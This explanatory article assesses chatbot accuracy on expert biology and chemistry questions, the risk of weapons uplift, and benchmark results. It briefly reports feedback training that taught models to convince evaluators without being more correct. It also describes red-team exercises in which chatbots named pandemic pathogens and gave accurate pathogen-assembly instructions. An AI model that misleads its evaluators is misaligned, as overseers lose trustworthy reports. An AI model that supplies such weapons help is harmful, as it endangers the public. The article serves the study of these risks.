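# Chatbot answers to expert questions in biology, chemistry and geopolitics: their depth, their reliability and the risk of misuse

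## What is the concern about chatbots that answer expert questions?

A chatbot is a general conversational system that runs on a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. People now ask chatbots questions in biology, chemistry and geopolitics that they would once have taken to a specialist, and get long, specific answers within seconds. The concern is that a correct, detailed answer may help someone do harm, and that a wrong but equally detailed answer may convince the person who asked.

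### How a chatbot produces an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, describes how developers make such a system. They first collect and clean text from across the internet. In pre-training, the model then works through billions or trillions of examples. For text, it predicts what comes next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the strength of the connections inside the model after each error. The model learns facts about chemistry or history because they help it predict text on those subjects, without anyone entering them by hand.

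Pre-training produces a model that can continue a passage but is not yet good at answering questions, so developers train it further. They show it examples of the work they want, and they reward some outputs and penalise others. Some of this feedback comes from people, who mark the answers they prefer. The feedback can be automatic where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or computer code. But people do not always prefer the correct answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made models better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. The risk is greatest in expert fields, where the person rating an answer may be unable to check it.

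The company then puts the model inside a product with web search, filters for harmful content and links to other software. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which helps with hard science questions. Web search provides recent facts, but the model still writes the reply and can misstate a good source.

A search engine returns documents that the reader has to choose among, understand and reconcile. According to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), a language model can also combine knowledge from many sources, explain it in terms a non-expert can follow, and point out factors that the user did not know to ask about. The paper left open whether the models of 2023 taught people better than a search engine did. A reader who gets stuck can also describe the difficulty to a chatbot and ask a follow-up question. However, a web page usually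 has an author and a date, and a reader can compare it with other pages, while a chatbot blends its sources into one answer with a uniform tone, so the weak sources no longer stand out.

### What makes an answer deep

The depth of an answer has four parts. An answer is specific if it gives names, quantities and conditions, and complete if it includes everything the asker needs. It fits if it takes account of the asker's situation. The fourth part is follow-up, which is the information the chatbot gives in response to further questions.

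When a home baker asks a chatbot why a loaf did not rise, the answer can vary in depth. A shallow answer is that the yeast was probably dead or the dough too cold, which is true but not very useful. A fuller answer lists the usual causes (old yeast, water hot enough to kill it, too much salt, a cold kitchen) and suggests testing the yeast by stirring a little into warm water with a pinch of sugar and looking for foam after ten minutes. A deep answer starts from what the baker has mentioned. The packet has been open for a year, the kitchen is at 17°C, and the dough grew slightly in the first hour. Slight growth means that some of the yeast is alive, so the chatbot advises waiting until the dough has doubled, however long that takes, and buying fresh yeast for next time. When the baker reports some hours later that the dough has doubled but collapses at a touch, the chatbot explains that it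 has stood too long and that kneading it briefly and letting it rise again may save it.

The list of causes and the foam test make the answer more specific and complete. Using the baker's details makes it fit their situation, and the exchange about the collapsed dough is a follow-up.

None of this guarantees that an answer is true. If the chatbot had told the baker to mix the yeast with water at 70°C, the answer would have been more specific than "warm water" and looked more expert, but water that hot would kill the yeast.

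### Why the two worries pull against each other

The worry about misuse starts from dual use, which means that the same knowledge can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A developer therefore cannot simply remove the harmful knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives examples of capabilities that help to find medicines but could also help someone make a weapon: reasoning over biological data, predicting chemical reactions and guiding laboratory experiments.

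One concern is that chatbots can hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact. People also tend to trust automated output without enough scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Expert questions make this worse because most people ask them when they lack the expertise to judge the answer.

Chatbot answers that are too unreliable to trust are also less useful for doing harm. Suppose a task has ten steps and one wrong step spoils the result. A chatbot that gets each step right 90% of the time will get all ten right only about 35% of the time. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get all ten right about 90% of the time. An improvement that looks modest in a table of test scores can therefore make a great difference to anyone who has to follow the instructions to the end.

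In his *Written Statement* (2023) to a US Senate forum, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist who chaired the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, described a preliminary experiment in which a few teams planned a biological attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some with the internet alone. The scientific parts of the plans did not differ significantly between the two groups. Casagrande suggested that the early models might make errors and fabricate information too often to support a scientific programme of many steps. He also said that the participants, many of them new to chatbots, might have used them badly. The experiment had too few teams to show which explanation is right.

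The same statement gives a reason not to count on errors to prevent misuse. Casagrande's team asked the models each of several dozen questions at least ten times, and the models answered almost all of them accurately at least sometimes. Earlier versions had done significantly worse. The ten-step calculation is also too simple, because it assumes that the user catches no mistakes. A trained scientist would catch some, while a beginner who gets ten different answers may not know which to believe. Errors therefore hinder a novice more than an expert, and they hinder both less as models improve. Greater accuracy helps honest users, but it also adds to the concern about misuse.

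### Uplift, tacit knowledge and expert baselines

Uplift is how much better people do a task with a chatbot than with other sources, usually the internet alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) use a similar definition in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, and note that such studies often assign people to the two conditions at random. If 30 of 100 people finish a task with the internet and 45 of 100 finish it with a chatbot, the uplift is 15 percentage points. If 45 finish it either way, the uplift is zero, even if the chatbot's answers look impressive. Researchers can rarely measure uplift on the tasks they fear most, because laws and weapons treaties restrict such studies and publishing the results could be dangerous. They test harmless substitutes instead, such as growing low-risk bacteria, and have to infer from the results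 how much a chatbot would help with the dangerous tasks.

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Without it, a novice may fail even with a correct written procedure. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a do-it-yourself person could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 novices, found that chatbots made no significant difference to how many completed a set of laboratory tasks. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chatbots can already supply some kinds of tacit knowledge, for instance by working out why an experiment failed, and that some can give advice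 over live video.

An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on a test under stated conditions. A virologist answering questions about plants is working outside their expertise, and a specialist with ten minutes and no internet will do worse than one with an afternoon and a library. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies' reports may claim a result "above human average" without defining how expert the humans were, which makes the claim hard to interpret. Under their standard, a report should describe who the people were, how the testers recruited them, how they performed, how the testers drew out that performance, and how their test differed from the model's.

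### How the three fields differ

Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, argued in July 2025 that materials are less of an obstacle to biological threats than to nuclear or radiological ones, so security depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and laboratory skill (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid...*). If he is right, a chatbot that spreads knowledge weakens one of the main protections, though it is unclear how far it can replace laboratory practice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote in January 2026 that biology was by far the area that worried him most, because it could do so much harm and is so hard to defend against, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026).

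Preventing misuse in chemistry depends more on controlling materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, lists toxic chemicals and their ingredients that governments must declare and restrict. Someone with a perfect explanation still has to obtain the substances and handle them safely. Like biology, chemistry has the advantage that a specialist can check the answers to most of its questions.

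Informed people disagree about many questions in geopolitics, such as whether sanctions worked or who bears most of the blame for a war, and no experiment can settle them. A researcher can score a chatbot on settled facts, or on forecasts once the events have happened. For many other questions, the only yardstick is the judgement of specialists, who differ among themselves. Laboratory skill and controlled materials hardly matter in geopolitics. The more obvious danger is a one-sided or invented account, so error is a greater concern than misuse.

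### How the concern arose

People worried about dual-use biology long before chatbots existed, but a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did much to tie that worry to chatbots. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise, in which a class tested whether chatbots could help non-experts cause a pandemic. Three groups of three or four non-scientists each had an hour with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and other chatbots. By the end, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and outlined how someone might obtain them. The paper concluded that language models would make agents capable of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents.

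The evidence supports much less than that conclusion. Soice and colleagues called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and not a rigorous set of experiments, and it had no repeated prompts or detailed records. The students had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, and they could use search engines on their own devices. No group worked with a search engine alone, so the exercise cannot show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have. Soice and colleagues also acknowledged that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. The exercise did show that the chatbots of 2023 would discuss the subject at length with people who had no training in it.

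Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer and the senior author of that paper, also took part in a demonstration for the White House that year. Dance writes in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* (New York Times, April 2026) that Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen that could cause mass death, and that the instructions were accurate. Esvelt put the unassembled components into test tubes, and a colleague took them in a box to a White House meeting on biological risks. Bloomberg Law's earlier *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that Casagrande carried a dozen test tubes into the grounds in a box slightly bigger than a Rubik's Cube.

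Officials could see from the box that the advice led to real materials. But an expert had asked the questions and could judge the replies, and neither account describes anyone assembling the components. The demonstration therefore provides little evidence about what a novice could have done, or what the same expert could have found without ChatGPT.

On 18 June 2025 the chatbot company OpenAI announced that it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, a threshold for deciding on extra safeguards. A model at that level could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. The company added that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier, though not an absolute one. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reports that OpenAI calls the danger "novice uplift".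 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Axios that the company worried less about wholly new threats than about people copying things that experts already knew well.

Within a month, on 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and, as expected, treated it as High. The *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI's safety document for the release, calls this a precaution and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Barak rejected the common objection that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that this might have been true in 2024 but was "definitely not true today".

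Barak relied on tests by OpenAI and its outside experts. A month earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that its assessments cannot firmly predict real-world misuse and rest on assumptions that are hard to test. The precaution has since become routine. In August 2026 the company updated the models behind ChatGPT for both free and paying users, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* treats the new releases as High in biology and chemistry.

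## How well do chatbots answer expert questions in biology?

On written tests, the best chatbots now answer many kinds of biology question better than specialists do. On one hard test of practical virology, the leading models of 2026 score more than twice the specialists' average. They do less well on long, open-ended research tasks, where specialists who work with them still report serious mistakes.

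### An early failure

Caspi (2024), in *An evaluation of ChatGPT and Bard (Gemini)*, put the same eight questions to ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. The questions came up in Caspi's job, which is to read and summarise scientific papers for a public database of enzymes. One question was who had named a certain *E. coli* protein. Another was a request for an enzyme from cyanobacteria with "ubiquinone" in its name, which was something of a trick because cyanobacteria do not make ubiquinone, and such names appear only where software has mislabelled a protein.

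Caspi gave three points for a fully correct answer, two for a mostly correct one, one for a mostly incorrect one and none for a completely incorrect one. ChatGPT scored 5 out of a possible 24, and Bard scored 13. ChatGPT averaged about 0.6 points a question, less than the one point given for a mostly incorrect answer. The chatbots left out information that a quick search would have found, and they mixed true statements with false ones. When Caspi challenged an answer, they sometimes gave a different one. Caspi concluded that checking the answers would take almost as long as researching the subject another way.

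Eight questions are very few, and the same person chose them and marked the answers. Most of the questions were about obscure facts, which a model working from memory is likely to get wrong. But the result fits what many users of the early chatbots found, and it gives an idea of how much the models have improved.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Specialists help each other with much more than looking up facts. For example, a biologist whose experiment has failed may show a colleague a photograph of the result and ask what went wrong. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well a model gives this kind of help.

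SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how the team collected and filtered its questions. They recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research, many of them at a scientific conference, and asked for problems from their own laboratory work. The virologists had almost six years of experience on average, and 68 of them contributed more than 500 questions. Other experts reviewed and edited each question, and neither side knew who the other was. People without the expertise then tried to answer the questions using a search engine, and the team removed the questions these people could answer.

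This left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Each describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The team excluded methods that biologists in many fields use and some material it considered too hazardous.

SecureBio uses two formats for its question tests, according to its assessment of an unreleased model. In one, the model writes an answer and a grader marks it against a list of criteria. In the other, the model is given several statements and has to select all the correct ones. VCT can be run in either format.

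The second format is strict. Suppose a question shows a photograph of a dense loaf and gives five statements about what the baker did wrong. Someone who misjudges even one statement gets no marks. A person who judges each statement correctly 74% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get all five right only about 22% of the time. At 85% per statement the score rises to about 44%, and at 90% to about 59%. Someone can therefore know a good deal about the subject and still score low on such a test.

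For the expert baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions on the methods they said they knew best. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, then the leading model, scored 43.8% on the whole test, whereas each virologist saw only a selection of the questions. SecureBio therefore also compared each virologist with o3 on that virologist's own selection, and o3 scored higher than 94% of them, though this figure doesn't show by how much.

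Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. SecureBio learned this only about a year later, when it had a test that could compare them.

The answer counted as correct for each question is one that a few virologists agreed on, so specialists' low scores, even on questions about their own speciality, mean that individual virologists often disagree with that consensus. SecureBio's explanation is that a specialist knows the practice of a few laboratories, while a model has learned from papers, online forums and patents across the whole field. Its answer may therefore resemble what a specialist would hear after asking many colleagues.

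This explanation is plausible, but it also means that answers that match prevailing opinion score higher on VCT. In a few cases, the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key, which may itself be wrong. SecureBio also asked some participants whether a model with such scores would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but none was using a language model at work.

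### Results from other tests

VCT covers one branch of biology, and a single test can be misleading. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran 27 models ten times on each of eight benchmarks covering molecular biology, genetics, the copying of DNA, virology and biosecurity. The models dated from November 2022 to April 2025, so Justen could compare older and newer models on the same questions.

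On VCT's text-only questions, the best score rose more than fourfold over this period, and o3 scored twice as high as the expert virologists. Several models also matched or beat experts on other difficult tests, including the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering helped little, contrary to Justen's expectation. The extended reasoning built into some newer models usually did help, so a user in 2025 would have gained more from choosing a reasoning model than from adding "think step by step" to a question.

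The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, found a similar rise on questions it had developed privately. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a biology test of more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as planning experiments and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. The models of 2022 scored about 40% below this baseline, and the best models of 2025 about 60% above it. These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so the best models scored roughly 61%.

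A model first beat the experts on troubleshooting in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model the institute tested did. The experts scored 44% in biology, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than that, which works out to a little over 80%.

Models took longer to catch up on questions with photographs. The institute based these questions on problems that beginners have when following a protocol (the written instructions for an experiment), such as how to read an instrument or what to do about a contaminated dish. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' advice was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory. Then the first models overtook the experts.

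SecureBio, by contrast, reports that a model first beat the median virologist in February 2024 on VCT, a test that consists mostly of questions with images. The expert baselines probably explain part of the difference. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the institute's three image tasks but only 22.1% on VCT, so a model needed a lower score to beat the experts on VCT.

The institute also asked models to write whole protocols, and scored each one out of ten. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and could not work. Models first passed this mark in late 2024. The institute then tested only some of the protocols in a laboratory, and found that those were feasible. Language models assign the scores, and the institute is still working on how to check their reliability. The laboratory work is therefore stronger evidence than the scores.

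### Scores in late 2026

The leading models now score well above o3 on VCT. In September 2026, Anthropic published the scores of three of them in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Who answered | Score on VCT | Share of experts outscored | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists, on their own methods | 22.1% | – | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) | 33.6% | 75% | SecureBio |
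| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | 94% | SecureBio |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | not given | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% | not given | Anthropic |

The small differences between the last three models mean little. Anthropic had recently updated the software it uses to run the test, and under the old version the order of two of them was reversed, with Opus 5 scoring 59% and Mythos 5 scoring 56%. The gap between o3 and these models is much larger, and differences in how the two organisations ran the test are unlikely to account for all of it.

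Anthropic also uses two longer tests, in which a model must plan a complex process in virology from beginning to end. It considers a score above 0.80 notable, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other.

Models from other companies have improved as well. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies, which it tests under identical conditions. The leading models' scores are above the expert baselines and still rising. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, cite SecureBio's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as evidence that models can outperform experts at troubleshooting laboratory work.

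### Where models still fall short of specialists

Specialists who spend hours working with a model are less impressed than these scores suggest. Mythos 5.1 scored more than twice the virologists' average on VCT, but biology experts judged it less useful than a knowledgeable specialist. They were on a panel that Anthropic asked to work through misuse scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. Their median rating was 2, which stands for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. A 3 stands for help comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 for rare insights that only a world-leading expert could provide.

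The reviewers praised the model's summaries of the scientific literature, but some of its numbers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and some turned out to be guesses. It almost never invented a citation but sometimes misreported a real paper's conclusions. It rarely produced a new idea and tended to arrive at the same design however the experts phrased the request. Its first plans were too optimistic, and it corrected them only when someone objected.

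Most of these faults are unlikely to appear in an answer to a VCT question, because the question describes a single difficulty and has an agreed answer. In a long project, the model has to identify the difficulties itself. Anthropic's experts mostly worked with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the faults are somewhat worse in that version, but it readily found similar ones in the released version.

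Anthropic also ran an exercise on a hypothetical crop disease, in which biologists worked with the model to plan how to make the crop resistant. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists instead. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from the specialists, and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. The specialists did notice that several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, so combining them had a drawback that was missing from the model's answers.

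Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the model's system card on a similar exercise, in which teams had 16 hours to work on a research problem with the model. One of the problems concerned viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model still cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were.

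Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this a modest improvement and agrees with Anthropic that the model does not reach the company's higher danger threshold for biology. But he asks Anthropic to say what result would have reached it, and he doubts that this kind of testing will detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Models also have weaknesses in tasks done on a computer. The UK AI Security Institute asked them to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering. Models from 2025 could find the necessary pieces in online databases but struggled to complete the design, for instance because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. On ABC-Bench, its test of such tasks, SecureBio compared models with PhD biologists who also had programming experience. According to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the leading models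 consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but had mixed results on tasks that required biological creativity.

In all of these exercises, models generally do best on questions that the scientific literature already answers, and they are less reliable at judging which of several ideas is worth pursuing.

### What a test score leaves out

A model can score well on a test from memory if its training text included the questions and answers. This was unlikely when VCT was new, because the questions came from the virologists' own experience and a web search did not turn up the answers. The risk grows as more people use a test. However, the UK institute found a similar rise in scores on its private questions, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

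Older tests, by contrast, can hide an improvement. Justen found that scores on three sets of biology questions had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that the tests contain errors. If the answer key is wrong for 8% of the questions, a model that makes no mistakes will score 92%.

Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) came to a similar conclusion in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Many tasks in biology benchmarks no longer provide useful information about new models, so flat scores on an old test do not show that models have stopped improving. The harder tasks are still informative, and recent gains have been largest on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risks.

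Automatic marking introduces its own errors. Anthropic plans to retire a DNA design test because the grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not function in a living cell. Scores can also be too low because testers did not get the model's best answers. Anthropic says that even experienced language model researchers find it difficult to get them.

A published score may also come from a model that most people cannot use. Refusals lower the score, so Anthropic ran several of its tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Someone who asks Fable a virology question may therefore get much less help than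 the underlying model can give.

VCT tests whether a model can give a specific answer that fits the situation in the question, which is only part of what makes an answer deep. It does not test follow-up, because the model gets only one question about each problem. An expert also chose the photograph and the details to include, whereas a beginner might photograph the wrong thing or leave out the fact that would have explained the failure.

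SecureBio accepts that asking such a detailed question takes some expertise. It replies that tutorials, manuals and chatbots can bring a beginner to the point where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems that people then need an expert to solve. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that beginners can tell what they are stuck on. When some of Anthropic's own staff with scientific training tested Mythos 5.1, they found they needed their expertise to phrase questions so that the answers were useful.

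Users can also make poor use of a good answer. Scale AI found that the best model working alone often did better than non-experts who had models to help them. Written tests also cannot measure whether someone has the manual skill to carry out the advice.

### From answering questions to designing molecules

Some newer tests use unpublished laboratory measurements to avoid leaked questions and disputed answer keys. In one that Anthropic has from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, the model receives a set of RNA sequences with their scores from an experiment, but almost no information about the experiment. It has to predict the scores of other sequences and then design new ones that score as high as possible.

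Since 2018, Dyno has given the same problem to 57 people, all from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. The people had up to three hours to work on it, and the models had up to two. Mythos 5.1 did better than three-quarters of the people at designing sequences and better than nine-tenths at predicting scores. In a second version, it had 24 hours and could read eight earlier attempts by another model, and it did better still. Because the problem gives little biological background, success depends at least as much on skill in data analysis as on knowledge of biology.

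In another of Dyno's problems, the model has to predict which of 1,000 altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still assemble correctly. The virus is of a harmless type that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Even without protein-analysis software, Mythos 5.1 did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model that specialises in proteins. The task has no human baseline.

Anthropic points out that a laboratory could use such predictions to filter its candidates and raise the share that work. A 10% success rate, though very poor in an exam, can be enough in design work, because a laboratory can test many candidates and may need only one that works. If each design independently has a 10% chance of working, a laboratory that tests 20 designs has about an 88% chance of finding at least one that works. If a filter doubles the success rate to 20%, the laboratory gets about the same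 chance from only ten designs.

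## How well do chatbots answer expert questions in chemistry?

Chatbots do well on chemistry questions that test knowledge or have a short, definite answer. On one broad test, the best models of 2024 outscored every chemist who took part. They make more mistakes when they have to keep track of a molecule's structure through several steps. Ordinary chemistry software handles structures reliably, so a chatbot that can use it makes fewer of these mistakes.

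### What a chemistry question requires

Chemistry combines words with symbols, calculation and reasoning about how reactions proceed. *ChemPro* (2026), a test of 45 models, points out that no single formal language covers all of these. A compound has a common name, a systematic name, a formula and a drawing, and a chatbot has to recognise it in any of these forms.

Ethyl acetate is the fruity-smelling solvent in many nail polish removers. A chatbot can recall its boiling point, about 77°C, but has to calculate that 44 grams of it contain half a mole (the mole is the unit chemists use to count molecules). Questions about structure often give the molecule in SMILES, a notation that writes it as a line of characters. Ethyl acetate is CC(=O)OCC, where C is a carbon atom, O is an oxygen atom, the equals sign is a double bond and the brackets hold a side branch. The notation leaves out most hydrogen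 atoms because the reader can work out where they belong. The same molecule can also be written from the other end, as CCOC(C)=O.

Interpreting a spectrum is harder, because it builds on the structure. In proton NMR, an instrument places a sample in a strong magnetic field and records signals from its hydrogen atoms. To predict the signals of ethyl acetate, a model has to:

1. Turn the string into a structure and add the hydrogens. This gives a CH₃ group, a carbon with a double-bonded oxygen, a second oxygen, a CH₂ group and another CH₃ group.
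2. Group the hydrogens that have the same surroundings. There are three groups, so there are three signals, with sizes in the ratio 3:2:3.
3. Work out how each signal splits. In a simple molecule like this one, a signal has one more peak than there are hydrogens on the neighbouring carbons. The first CH₃ has no such neighbours and gives a single peak, the CH₂ gives four peaks, and the last CH₃ gives three.
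4. Estimate where each signal appears on the instrument's scale. The single peak is near 2.0, the group of four near 4.1 because oxygen is next to it, and the group of three near 1.3.

A model can make a mistake at any of these steps. If it treats the two CH₃ groups as identical, it will predict two signals instead of three. An error in the first step can be harder to notice. If the model puts the second oxygen on the wrong side of the double-bonded carbon, the structure becomes methyl propanoate, a different compound made of the same atoms. This compound also gives a single peak, a group of four and a group of three in the ratio 3:2:3. Only the positions differ, with the single peak near 3.7 instead of 2.0, so a reader who doesn't know the usual positions wouldn't notice the error.

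### ChemBench and its human chemists

The best-known comparison of chatbots with chemists is ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. It has more than 2,700 questions, most of them multiple choice, covering the main branches of chemistry as well as toxicity and safety. The team wrote some of the questions by hand and generated others from databases.

For comparison, 19 chemists answered questions from a subset of 236. They could use web search and other tools on some of the questions. OpenAI's o1, the best model, scored almost twice as high as the best chemist. On the full set, o1 scored 64% and the older GPT-4o scored 61%.

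The models were surprisingly poor at predicting how many signals a compound would show in an NMR spectrum, which required them to work out its structure from a text string. They were also often no better than chance at predicting which of two molecules a medicinal chemist would prefer. Mirza and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. For several models, the stated confidence had little to do with whether the answer was right, even on questions about chemical safety, where a confident mistake could injure someone.

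The comparison favours models in one respect, because few chemists work across the whole subject and most of the 19 must have faced many questions outside their speciality. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) also argues that someone can often answer a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong options, without the chemical reasoning it was meant to test. The small gap between o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and GPT-4o, which does not, fits this argument. ChemBench therefore provides good evidence that chatbots know a great deal of chemistry, but weaker evidence that they can reason about it. The models it tested are also about two years old.

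### Newer results

OpenAI released a harder test, FrontierScience, on 16 December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning*. Older tests had become too easy. On GPQA, the graduate-level test mentioned above, GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, compared with 70% for experts. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with two parts, both covering physics, chemistry and biology. For the Olympiad part, 42 former medallists and coaches from international science competitions wrote problems with short answers. For the Research part, 45 scientists wrote problems from their own fields that should take a researcher at least three to five hours. GPT-5 marks the answers using a scheme that gives up to ten points for correct steps and conclusions, and an answer needs seven points to count as a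 success. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems* lists the results for several models.

| Model | Olympiad | Research |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% |
| Grok 4 | 66.2% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77% | 25% |

These scores cover all three sciences, but the models did best in chemistry in both parts. GPT-5.2's Research score rose from 18% to 25% when the testers let it reason for longer.

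The Research scores may make the models look worse than they are. An answer that earns six points counts as a failure, so a model with a score of 25% may still have got much of the chemistry right in the answers that failed. The writers also discarded or changed problems that OpenAI's models solved, which lowers the scores of similar models. No human experts have taken the test, so it cannot show whether a chemist would do better.

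The UK AI Security Institute has compared models with human experts on a private set of more than 280 chemistry questions. The experts scored 48%, ten percentage points more than biology experts scored on the biology set. In December 2025 the institute described the models' performance in chemistry as "quickly catching up" with their performance in biology. A model would need to score about 77% in chemistry to beat the chemists by 60%, the relative margin by which the best models beat the biologists.

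The published chemistry scores for 2026 models come mostly from Anthropic's system cards. Claude Mythos 5 scored 90.1% in organic chemistry, the chemistry of carbon compounds, according to a reader's summary of the June *System Card*. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for the next version, reports a rise from 66% to 69% on "Organic Chemistry v2". The name suggests a revised and harder test, so the lower scores do not mean that the models got worse.

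Other researchers have begun to test whole research processes instead of single answers. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) describes several such tests, including one in which a system has to rediscover an established finding, and adds unsolved problems in the theoretical sciences. A model cannot have memorised the solutions to these problems, but its work is much harder to mark.

### Where models lose track of the molecule

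Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ChemInsight*, tried to find out why chemistry is difficult for models. They wrote 203 questions, mainly in organic chemistry, and grouped them into 50 bundles. In 23 bundles, the questions depend on each other and get steadily harder.

A model gets ordinary points for each correct answer, and extra "depth" points for how much of a bundle of linked questions it completes. If it completes a share *w* of the bundle, its depth points are twice its ordinary points multiplied by sin³(π*w*/2). For a bundle worth ten ordinary points, a model that earns all ten gets 20 depth points, one that earns eight gets about 13.8, and one that earns five gets about 3.5. The formula favors a model that follows one problem to the end over one that answers the easy part of many problems.

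Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the ten models, earned 27.8% of the ordinary points and 10.7% of the depth points. The human experts, who were chemistry students at leading universities, earned 36.3% of the ordinary points. Experienced chemists might have done better.

On a second set of 50 simpler questions, the reasoning models correctly predicted a property of a compound about 90% of the time. They scored between 44.5% and 78.8% when turning a common name into a systematic one, and between 29.4% and 56.6% when writing a compound's structure in SMILES. A model may therefore predict a compound's properties correctly but get its structure wrong.

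Hu and colleagues attribute about 82% of the variation in overall scores to the questions that require an answer in SMILES. This is partly due to the test's design, because questions that involve producing a structure carry 172 of its 262 points. The paper appeared in November 2026, but the models date from 2025, so current models may do considerably better.

Reactions are difficult for similar reasons. A reaction mechanism describes which bonds break and form at each step. *Learning Mechanistic Reasoning for Chemical Reactions with Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on three sets of mechanism problems, 319 in total, from undergraduate to research level. On the first set, Gemini 3 Pro reproduced the whole expected mechanism 22.3% of the time, and no model solved much of the other two. The marking may be too strict, since a mechanism that differs from the expected one can also be chemically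 plausible.

Chemists also need to know which solvent, temperature and catalyst will give the most product. *RxnOptBench* (2026) tests this using tables of real experiments in papers from 2025. A model has to pick the best conditions, with or without earlier results to learn from, and gets partial credit for a choice that worked fairly well. The best of nine leading general models fell well short of a perfect score. Specialised chemistry models did no better than chance when several conditions varied at once, so extra training on chemistry does not guarantee better judgement about experiments.

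### Chatbots with chemistry tools

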